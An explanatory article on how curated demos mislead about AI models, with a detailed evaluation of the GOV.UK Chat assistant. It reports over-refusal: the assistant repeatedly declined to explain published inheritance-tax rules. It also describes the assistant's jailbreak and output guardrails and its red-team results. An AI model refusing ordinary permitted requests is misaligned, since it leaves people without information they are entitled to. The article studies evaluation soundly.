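A polished clip can hide most of the faults that evaluators look for. The rail company's might run for 40 seconds.

| What the clip hides | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Discarded attempts | The film crew kept the 14th take |
| The choice of prompt | The passenger has a single ticket because return tickets confuse the assistant |
| Editing | The presenter corrected the assistant, and the editor cut the correction |
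| Waiting time | A 7.9-second wait lasts one second on screen |
| Tool errors | The claims system timed out twice before the take that worked |
| Refusals | The fraud filter blocked the presenter's first wording |
| Unsupported citations | A link appears under the answer, but nobody opens it |

A live demonstration rules out editing and most discarded attempts, but the company still chooses the prompt. If the assistant always succeeds with single tickets and always fails with return tickets, the company can demonstrate single tickets repeatedly without revealing the failure. A rehearsed demonstration therefore shows how the assistant handles the rehearsed task but provides little evidence about other tasks.

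### Google's two demonstrations in 2023

In February 2023, Google advertised its chatbot Bard with an answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, written for a nine-year-old. Bard credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers soon pointed out that a telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004. Someone at Google had picked this answer to represent the product, so even a chosen example can be wrong. The answer read well, which people tend to notice when they choose examples.

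In December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and talk about what they were doing. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Gemini had responded to still images and typed prompts. In the video, it identifies a rubber duck's material after hearing that the duck squeaks, but the team had told it about the squeak in text. It also seems to invent a geography game, but the prompt had given it the rules and examples of right and wrong answers.

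Google's researchers also picked the best interactions before editing them together, according to Assembly's *Google Faces Backlash for Fabricating AI Interactivity*. Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, reported that Hsiao, a Google vice-president, insisted the video was "completely real", though shortened in parts. Her defence is partly fair because the prompts and outputs were genuine, but the spoken conversation, the most impressive part, never took place.

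Google had disclosed much of this outside the video. TechRadar's *That mind-blowing Gemini AI demo was staged, Google admits* notes that the YouTube description mentioned the reduced waiting time and shortened replies. A blog post also explained how the team had made the video. Anyone who saw only the video would have missed both, so a disclosure works better inside the clip.

### Failures on stage

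Two of Meta's live demonstrations at its Connect event in September 2025 failed. In the first, a chef asked the company's smart glasses for help with a recipe. The glasses were running Live AI, which gives continuous advice based on what the wearer is doing. The chef tried several times to reach the next step, then gave up. In the second, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could not answer a WhatsApp call with the glasses. Zuckerberg blamed the Wi-Fi both times, according to UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage*.

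Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, later gave different reasons. The chef's command had started Live AI on every pair of the glasses in the building, and Meta had routed all that traffic to one development server. "We DDoS'd ourselves, basically," Bosworth said, referring to an attack that floods a server with requests (quoted in *Meta's failed smart glasses demos had nothing to do with the Wi-Fi*). The failed call came from a bug that Meta had never seen and has since fixed, according to TechRadar's *'We DDoS'd ourselves'*.

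TweakTown's *Meta explains how its 'next big thing' fell flat on its face* reports that Bosworth called these failures of the demonstration rather than the product. That is a reasonable description of the first failure, since Meta had set up the special routing for the event and a cook at home would not encounter it. It is less convincing for the second, because a bug that stops someone from answering a call is a fault in the product, however rare. Meta also shared a pre-recorded demonstration to show what the glasses could do, according to S&P Global (2025). The public could not tell from two live failures and one prepared success how often the glasses work.

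A year later, OpenAI had a similar problem with Dots, agents that keep working between conversations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced them as "remarkably capable, always-on" at a developer event on September 29, 2026, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (2026). When a colleague gave a Dot a task on stage, it acknowledged the request, was silent for about 10 seconds and then replied that it was still checking. The presenter joked that it was having a "slow morning".

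Reports differ on what the task was. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI's new AI agent has a 'slow morning'* (2026) describes a request for an update on the previous night's user testing, while IT之家's *尴尬时刻：OpenAI全天候智能体dots首次公开演示卡壳* (2026) describes preparations for the launch of a fictional music app. These may have been parts of the same request. The difference affects how to interpret the pause, because ten seconds is slow for reading out a summary but fast for preparing a launch. Someone who had left the agent to work in the background might not have noticed the delay.

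A failure on stage is stronger evidence than a failure in a random screenshot, because the company chose the task and had good reason to rehearse it. But failures attract more coverage than successes. If companies gave 100 live demonstrations a year and 95 went well, most people would hear about the other five.

### What a demonstration can establish

One genuine success shows that an assistant can do something. OpenAI's launch material for Dots describes an agent that noticed its user had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it and sent it once the user approved. If the account is accurate, the product can do this, but nobody outside the company knows how many other testers' agents missed a forgotten invoice.

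For tasks such as programming, where tests can pick out a good attempt, one success may be enough. A demonstration also explains a product more quickly than a table of results. A short clip could show passengers where the "Confirm claim" button is and that they have to press it.

Demonstrations are stronger evidence when outsiders choose the prompts, though companies may still influence the result. Before it launched GPT-5, OpenAI invited five developers to its headquarters, paid them for a couple of hours of experiments and had a professional crew film them. Willison (2025), one of the five, disclosed the payment and the confidentiality agreement. The developers could try their own ideas, but OpenAI chose the participants and released the finished video. Filming took place about two weeks before the launch, so the video couldn't show the later router failure.

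Independent testers avoid some of these problems, but they also choose what to report. Furze (2025) tested an earlier OpenAI agent after repeatedly seeing its promotional video on social media, and called it "Unfinished, Unsuccessful, and Unsafe" in the title of *Initial Impressions of OpenAI's Agents*. Furze admits to being highly cynical about technology companies' advertising.

Reviewers of Dots were more positive. The journalist Casey Newton gave an agent real work, including emails, a bookkeeper's questions and an insurance form that required finding a lease and researching city websites. Newton found the agent highly capable after limited testing, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Voorhees, who had attended the launch, reported in *OpenAI's Dots* (2026) using the product more and more over the following days. These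 accounts are better evidence of everyday usefulness than a ten-second stage demonstration because the tasks came from the reviewers' own lives, but a few reviews, good or bad, can't establish a success rate.

### Screenshots of failures

The selection argument also applies to bad answers. If an assistant handles a million conversations a day and gets 99.9% of them right, it produces about 1,000 failures a day. An assistant that gets 99% right produces about 10,000. Either is more than enough to fill a popular thread of absurd replies, so such a thread can't show which assistant is better.

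In December 2026, a clip spread online of Emma, an AI avatar made by Nuance Labs. When someone asked it to say the letter "A" 100 times, it produced garbled sounds resembling screams and laughter, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Avatar 'Emma' Melts Down Into Screams and Laughter* (2026). The clip shows that the avatar can fail in this way, but it doesn't help much in predicting an ordinary conversation, because few people make that request and people are unlikely to share a clip of an avatar reciting the letter correctly.

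A screenshot can also leave out earlier messages, including one that told the assistant to give a wrong answer. Testers can check a suspicious case by sending the same prompt in 20 new conversations. If the fault appears in 15 of them, it is common for that prompt, but it may still be rare across the whole service.

Even so, a single confirmed failure can be important even when a single success isn't. If the rail assistant once shows a passenger another customer's address, the company should investigate without waiting for an estimate of how often this happens. The errors that outside testers have found in GOV.UK Chat should also be investigated, but not used to estimate its error rate.

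### How people generalise from examples

Experiments suggest that viewers often draw broad conclusions from an example instead of treating it as a single, selected case. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites older research in which people became more confident in a spreadsheet simply because it produced values, even though nothing showed whether the values were right. It also cites interviews in which developers said they learned what a tool could do partly from other users' experiences.

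Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from a language model's answer to one question to its likely performance on another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and then estimated again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the estimate did not change. When people did generalise, they could be badly wrong. Some became more confident that a model could do basic arithmetic after seeing it calculate an economic quantity correctly, but the model then got the arithmetic wrong.

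The researchers also trained a small language model to predict people's estimates and compared the predictions with eight models' actual answers. They concluded that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences, but the evidence for this is thin. At the strictest setting, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392, a gap that could easily be due to chance with only 500 sampled pairs of questions. There is stronger evidence that people's expectations poorly matched all eight models. The score at that setting is roughly the average doubt people had about questions the model would get wrong, so they gave even wrong answers about a 60% chance of being right. The models are now old, but people may not have become better at judging new ones.

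Curated demonstrations can mislead people partly because they assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) asked participants to predict ChatGPT's results on school mathematics problems. The version they used got 82% right, and its mistakes had no relation to how difficult people found the problems. Participants still expected it to do better on easy ones. A success on a hard problem raised their expectations more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered them more than a failure on a hard one. A launch video of an assistant passing a professional exam and a screenshot of one failing to count letters could therefore both influence people's expectations more than they should.

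The same researchers showed 905 current or expectant parents a selection of real errors from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. One group saw useless answers that were close to the subject, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. The other group saw equally useless answers that seemed stranger, such as advice on baby food. Afterwards, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles. In the first group, 3.3% went on to use the chatbot, compared with 1.3% in the second, but that difference rests on only about 21 users. Raux says in Colloquy's *Pitfalls of Anthropomorphism* that 95% of Dewey's answers were helpful, so people who turned it down because of a few strange errors may have missed out on a good service.

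People's impressions of an assistant can carry over to unrelated tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked on grammar, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated assistant whose accuracy varied by task. For every 10 points that their estimate of its accuracy rose during one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. They then adjusted to the new results at about half the rate implied by probability theory. A passenger who had seen the rail assistant write a charming poem might therefore trust it too much with a refund, and be slow to correct that impression. However, the assistant in the experiment gave scripted answers, and the effect could be weaker with a product that people know well.

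Using a product doesn't fully erase the effect of its advertising. In an experiment reported in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people saw a page that described the AI model they were about to use accurately, as better than it was, or as worse. Before using it, people who saw the flattering description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who saw the unflattering one. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The remaining gap is more striking because the design gave weaker models, on average, to the people who saw the flattering description.

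The quality of the finished work depended on the model people actually used, not on how it had been described. People's opinions rose or fell mainly according to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it, and the quality of their work had no detectable effect. The sessions were short, so opinions might reflect work quality more closely after months of use. But if a company collects user ratings soon after a launch campaign, those ratings may partly reflect the expectations the campaign created.

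### What to publish with a demonstration

A company can make a clip of a success far more informative by reporting what happened in the other attempts. The same clip is strong evidence of a good assistant if 19 of 20 attempts succeeded, and of a bad one if only 1 did. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) shows how to present such counts to the public. Its participants decided whether they would let a robot do a household task. For pouring corn into a pan, they saw the robot's estimate of its own success (8 times out of 10), the ways it might fail, such as spilling the corn on the floor, and its actual record on a similar task (3 out of 5). The actual record is more trustworthy than the estimate, but with only five attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 88%.

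The rail company could put this notice at the start of its video:

"We drew 50 refund requests at random from October's messages and tried each one once. The assistant handled 44 correctly. You are watching the version passengers use handle the first request on the list, at normal speed and without cuts."

The notice covers the number of attempts, the choice of prompts, the timing and the results of a random sample. The sample's 44 successes and six failures imply a true success rate of roughly 76% to 94%, which is more useful to a passenger than anything in the clip. The company should also show one of the failures so that passengers know what to watch for.

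An unedited demonstration of several tasks in a row is also harder to get by recording many takes and keeping the best one. An assistant that succeeds 20% of the time would need about 3,100 takes, on average, to complete five random tasks in a row, while one that succeeds 95% of the time would need one or two. Such a demonstration is stronger evidence only if the company didn't choose tasks it knew were easy.

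Even with random sampling, a company could draw five samples and publish the one with the best results. It can rule this out by publishing the list of requests before running the test. At a live event, it could number the 200 test messages and let the audience choose which ones to try.

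## One assistant measured in every respect: GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat uses guidance from the British government's website to answer questions about tax, benefits, driving and other public services. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, built the first prototype in July 2023. It added the assistant to the GOV.UK app in March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on May 14. GDS has published figures on accuracy, refusals and speed, and outsiders have published their own tests, so most of the measurements can be applied to this product.

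### From question to answer

When a user types a question such as "How do I apply for a UTR?" (the number that identifies a taxpayer), GOV.UK Chat first searches the message for email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, according to a record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025. If it finds one, it rejects the message and tells the user why. This check will miss people's names, and it would presumably reject a message that includes a phone number to ask whether it really belongs to the tax authority, HMRC. A language model then checks whether the message is a jailbreak attempt, meaning an attempt to trick the assistant into a harmful or inappropriate reply.

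The router works by tool calling. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the language model picks the response from a fixed set that best suits what the user seems to want. The router treats greetings, requests for advice and genuine questions differently, and the question about the UTR would go to the search.

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but GDS excludes from the search the types of document that are likely to contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot. About 100,000 pages remained in October 2025, and the launch material gives 80,000. The software splits the pages at their headings and looks for the sections closest in meaning to the question, giving extra weight to current and authoritative ones. The model, which was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in the 2025 record, writes an answer from these sections and links to the pages it used. If the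 guidance covers only part of the question, the model gives a partial answer.

Another call to a language model then checks the finished answer for personal data, political rhetoric and other unwanted content. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a technical note, shows that this check returns the numbers of any rules the answer breaks. The user sees the answer only if it passes. According to *Output guardrails* (2024), GDS decided to add the check in 2024 after red teaming exposed problems that the team didn't think it could fix by rewriting the model's instructions.

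### Six criteria and three kinds of test

GDS judges the assistant by six criteria. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives figures for some of them.

| Criterion | What it requires | Result reported after the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer keeps to the guidance that the search found | No figure |
| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the assistant handles out-of-scope questions correctly | 88% of in-scope questions answered |
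| Factual accuracy | Every fact matches GOV.UK | 90% of answers accurate, by a standard that also penalises omissions |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details | No separate figure |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | No figure |
| Reputational safety | The risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content is low | All 508 jailbreak attempts blocked |

Most day-to-day evaluation is automated. The team's software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, tests one component at a time by comparing its output with the expected output. It measures the router's precision and recall for each type of message, and uses models to grade answers for groundedness, relevance, factual precision and factual recall. The software's documentation mentions Amazon's Nova models as graders. Using them to grade answers written by Claude should reduce the risk of a grader scoring its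 own model family too highly. Engineers can also test against a frozen copy of the search index, described in *govuk-chat*, so that they don't mistake a change in the guidance for a change in the assistant.

Experts from GDS and other departments read conversations and grade answers. Security specialists, including the government's AI Security Institute, try to make the assistant misbehave. Software also monitors live conversations and flags possible problems for people to review. GDS wants every change to improve at least one criterion without harming the others.

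The 508 blocked jailbreaks are good evidence that ordinary attempts fail. By the rule of three, the success rate is below about 0.6%, provided future attempts resemble these. But attackers change their methods, and GDS could count only the attempts it recognised. DSIT acknowledges that nobody can guarantee every attempt will fail. GDS hasn't published how many harmless questions the same checks blocked, so the jailbreak result doesn't show whether the assistant refuses too often.

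### The two pilots

GDS has tested the assistant on the public in two large pilots.

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Questions per user | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Answers that staff reviewed | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses analysed | 576 | 45 |

The groups were very different. The web pilot began in late 2024 with business users and OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*. The app pilot ran for four weeks in autumn 2025 with Claude. Its users installed a test version of the app on Apple devices, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most people. They also asked more than twice as many questions per person as users in the weeks after the assistant's quiet release, who averaged about 1.9 each.

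In the follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. With only 45 responses, the true share who found it useful could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 84%, even if the people who replied were typical. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports similar figures from an early trial with 157 survey responses. Nearly 70% found that version useful and just under 65% were satisfied, although its answers fell short of GOV.UK's standard. Satisfaction therefore seems a poor guide to accuracy here, perhaps because users can't see most of the errors.

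In the web pilot, some people got no answer to in-scope questions because their wording was too unclear for the assistant to answer with confidence. GDS responded by letting the assistant ask a clarifying question. The answer rate for in-scope questions is now 88%, but GDS hasn't published the earlier rate, so nobody outside can tell how much the change helped. GDS also hasn't said whether a clarifying question counts as an answer. If it does, a user who closed the app instead of replying would be counted as having received an answer.

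If the 88% and the 90% apply to the same sort of questions, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions would get an accurate answer, 9 would get an inaccurate one and 12 would get no answer.

### Why answers take ten seconds

The team measured an average response time of 10.7 seconds. The latest models were more accurate but slower, and GDS chose accuracy. It considers the wait acceptable because people still save time, although that depends on the alternative. In its record, DSIT describes the assistant as faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK but only "comparable" to using the site's search engine. GDS hasn't published a median or a 95th percentile, so the longest waits are unknown.

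The team also asked 144 people to rate answers at four simulated speeds and in three response modes. Satisfaction rose with faster answers, but the team has not published the speeds or the size of the rise. If each person saw just one of the 12 combinations, only about 12 people rated each.

Streaming also tested well, but the final safety check needs the finished answer, so streaming would require a redesign that GDS expects to take substantial work. Checking each sentence separately would mean ten checks for a ten-sentence answer and, as with the rail assistant, could still miss an omitted condition. When GDS designed the safety check in 2024, it listed delay and cost among the drawbacks of making several calls to the model.

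### What the 90% covers

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so an answer can fail for omitting one condition even if every sentence in it is true. This strict standard makes 90% more impressive than the same score on a test that counts only false statements. GDS says that many of the failed answers did answer part of the question. The failures range from harmless omissions to mistakes that could cost someone thousands of pounds, and GDS hasn't published the proportions.

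Subject experts and automated tools shared the grading. It is unclear how many answers each graded, how often they agreed and how often the automated tools were wrong. Graders can easily miss omissions, which could raise the score substantially. For example, a grader that passed 97% of accurate answers and half of inaccurate ones would give a score of 90% to an assistant that was actually accurate 85% of the time.

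The number of answers behind the figure is also unknown. Staff reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the app pilot, but GDS hasn't said that the 90% comes from them. If it does, and if the questions were a random sample, sampling error alone would give a range of about 88% to 91%. The 1,338 are almost exactly half of the pilot's questions. The rest may have been out of scope, unanswered or not reviewed.

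The test questions and their ideal answers aren't public either. DSIT describes the manual review results as estimates for "internal communication and stakeholder alignment". That is a sensible use for them, but they are a weak basis for a public claim. In the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence*, Lloyd (2026) mentioned "independent evaluation" but didn't name an evaluator or give a result.

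The improvement from 76% is probably real, because the team replaced the model and reworked the search, the router and the instructions. Its size is less certain, because GDS hasn't identified the version that scored 76% or confirmed that both versions were tested on the same questions, and business owners' questions may be harder than the general public's. GDS also claims, again without figures, that the assistant scores higher than consumer chatbots on government questions. CitizenQuery-UK's results don't show whether this is true, because it didn't include GOV.UK Chat.

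### What outsiders found when they asked about tax

Tax specialists began testing the assistant as soon as it launched. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British charity initiative, asked it common tax questions in May 2026 and published examples in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Which? tested it with questions its readers often ask. The Times reported tests by Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer, and Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes one of the exchanges.

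| Tester | Subject of the question | What the assistant did | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LITRG | Whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return | Gave the £10,000 threshold and mentioned other factors | Correct and useful |
| LITRG | Capital gains tax on a house given to a sister | Answered that no tax would arise | Wrong, because the law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value |
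| LITRG | Repaying a winter fuel payment with a £33,000 pension | Answered no, then suggested checking total income | Misleading if other income takes the total over £35,000 |
| Which? | Reducing inheritance tax | Declined repeatedly | No help |
| Which? | Tax on rent | Gave the main allowance, limits and deadline | Correct but left out rules on expenses and mortgage interest |
| Which? | New rules on digital tax records | Gave the thresholds and dates | Detailed and useful |
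| The Times | Tax-free childcare if income rises by £1,000 from £99,000 | Answered that the parent would stay eligible | Left out the £100,000 limit |

The capital gains answer is the worst of these. It looks right but is wrong, which would make it Severity 0 on Adobe's scale. Someone who relied on it could give away a house and then get a large tax bill. The winter fuel answer contains the necessary warning, but a reader who stops after the first sentence will miss it.

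The childcare answer is more debatable. Murray (2025) confirmed for the Treasury in *Childcare* that the limit is £100,000 of adjusted net income, which is taxable income after certain deductions. A parent with exactly £100,000 still qualifies, so the conclusion may have been right. But savings interest or another £1 of salary could take the parent over the limit. The assistant reportedly said that no upper limit affected the parent at that level, and it didn't ask about other income. DSIT disputed the criticism, telling National Technology News that the assistant had responded appropriately to Neidle's questions (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). If the report of the exchange is correct, that defence is hard to reconcile with GDS's own standard, which requires an answer to include all the necessary details.

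The refusals about inheritance tax seem to have come from different parts of the system. The first replies, such as "I cannot give advice", look like the router's response to a request for advice. On the third attempt, the assistant said that its response didn't meet the content guidelines, which suggests that the model wrote an answer and the final check blocked it. Rephrasing the question, as the assistant suggested, didn't help. The assistant could have explained the published rules on gifts and allowances without recommending anything, so this looks like over-refusal. These refusals might not lower the 88% answer rate, however, because evaluators may class requests for advice as out of scope.

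Outside testers can also be too strict. Which? criticised the assistant for replying that someone who earns £12,570 doesn't start paying income tax, because tax begins with the next penny. The reply was correct, and few people would lose anything by relying on it.

### Why these tests don't refute the 90%

An assistant that is 90% accurate has an 88% chance of giving at least one wrong answer to 20 random questions. The testers also chose their questions and which replies to print, so their examples have the same weakness as other curated ones. LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax was probably below 90%, but it published no count and acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the government's. Even if it had found eight accurate answers to ten random questions, the true rate could have been anywhere from 49% to 94%.

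The 90% figure isn't enough to rebut the critics either, because it is an average over all topics. If tax made up 30% of questions, the assistant could get 76% of those right and 96% of the rest, and still average 90%. Tax is among the subjects people ask about most, and there are reasons to expect it to be harder. The right answer often depends on details that users leave out. ICAEW's *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) points out that the assistant doesn't search HMRC's manuals, which contain more detailed rules, so an answer could match the guidance perfectly and still be an incomplete account of the law.

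Users bear most of the consequences of an error. According to Which?, people who act on a wrong answer still owe the tax and may face a penalty. HMRC may be bound by its own wrong advice in narrow circumstances, but this is difficult to argue when the assistant repeatedly warns users to check the guidance. The warnings may not be enough. In the first trial, some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

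Before the launch, the minister responsible for digital government told The Times that the assistant was "much more accurate than the human context". That may be true, since helpline staff make mistakes too, but GDS would need to test the assistant and the staff on the same questions to show it. A fair comparison would also give staff credit for asking about missing details or passing a difficult case to a specialist.

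### A test that would settle the matter

The test needs a random sample of the tax questions people really ask. GDS keeps questions for 12 months, so it could draw 400 from those asked since the launch and remove any personal details. It could draw another 400 on other subjects for comparison. Evaluators would have to decide which questions are in scope before seeing any answers, so that they couldn't drop an awkward refusal by ruling its question out of scope afterwards.

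Tax specialists from outside government would write the reference answers, using the law and the guidance in force on the day of the test. They would mark the facts an answer must include, such as the £100,000 limit. Two of them would independently grade each of the assistant's answers, with separate categories for false statements, harmful omissions, harmless omissions and refusals. Grading against the law as well as the guidance would show whether a mistake came from the assistant or from a gap in what it can search.

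Evaluators should enter the questions in the app, starting a new conversation for each one. The assistant uses earlier messages as context, and *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) advises users to clear their chats before changing the subject because this makes answers more accurate. A separate set of longer conversations would show how much accuracy falls when users change the subject without clearing the chat. According to *Support GOV.UK Chat*, departments already have a web interface for testing, and using it would be quicker if it gives the same answers as the app.

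If 360 of the 400 tax answers were accurate, the true rate would probably be between 87% and 93%, and the claim of 90% would hold for tax. If only 320 were accurate, the range would be 76% to 84%, and the critics would be right that tax is a weak point. Asking each question five times would also show how often all five answers are accurate, which would give the missing reliability figure. GDS should publish the questions, reference answers and grades so that others can repeat the test when the model changes.

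Outsiders could run a weaker version without the government's help. LITRG, for instance, could publish 400 questions from its own work before typing any of them into the app, then report every result. Those questions might be harder than average, but readers would know how many the assistant got wrong.

### Who can use it

The assistant is available only in the app, which requires a phone or tablet with at least iOS 16 or Android 10, so people without a recent device can't use it. Users must also sign in with a GOV.UK One Login account, but they don't have to prove their identity, which helps people without a passport or driving licence. Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot* quotes charity workers who fear that the people most in need of support will be left out.

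The assistant also supports only English. Which? reports that the government decided against translation because it can't yet guarantee accurate results. That choice is defensible, given how much worse chatbots did in Hindi on the BBC news questions, but it excludes some of the people who find the English guidance hardest to read.

Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026) describes accessibility changes to keep the text box usable when people enlarge the text and to have screen readers announce the character limit. Some faults were more serious. According to the *Accessibility statement for the GOV.UK app*, people who navigate with an external keyboard can't select individual links in the assistant's answers, and the screen doesn't scroll automatically to follow the user's place in a very long answer. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government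 services faster to access* lists both as faults in the Android version and says the government hadn't confirmed a fix when the article appeared. The link fault is more than an inconvenience, because checking the linked guidance is the main protection against a wrong answer.

### Figures since the launch

Usage was modest at first. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions between the release on March 26 and the official launch in May. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users by then, so only about 1.4% had tried the assistant. GDS hadn't advertised it, so this is a poor measure of demand.

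GDS also reported "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot. National Technology News presented this as accuracy matching the 90%, but GDS gave no number and didn't say which aspects of performance it meant. Its August post on design contains no new figures for accuracy or use, and no later ones appear to be public. In March, GDS planned to start testing ways to bring the assistant to the GOV.UK website later in 2026. Those tests would reach people without a recent phone, whose questions may differ from those of the 641 people in the app pilot.
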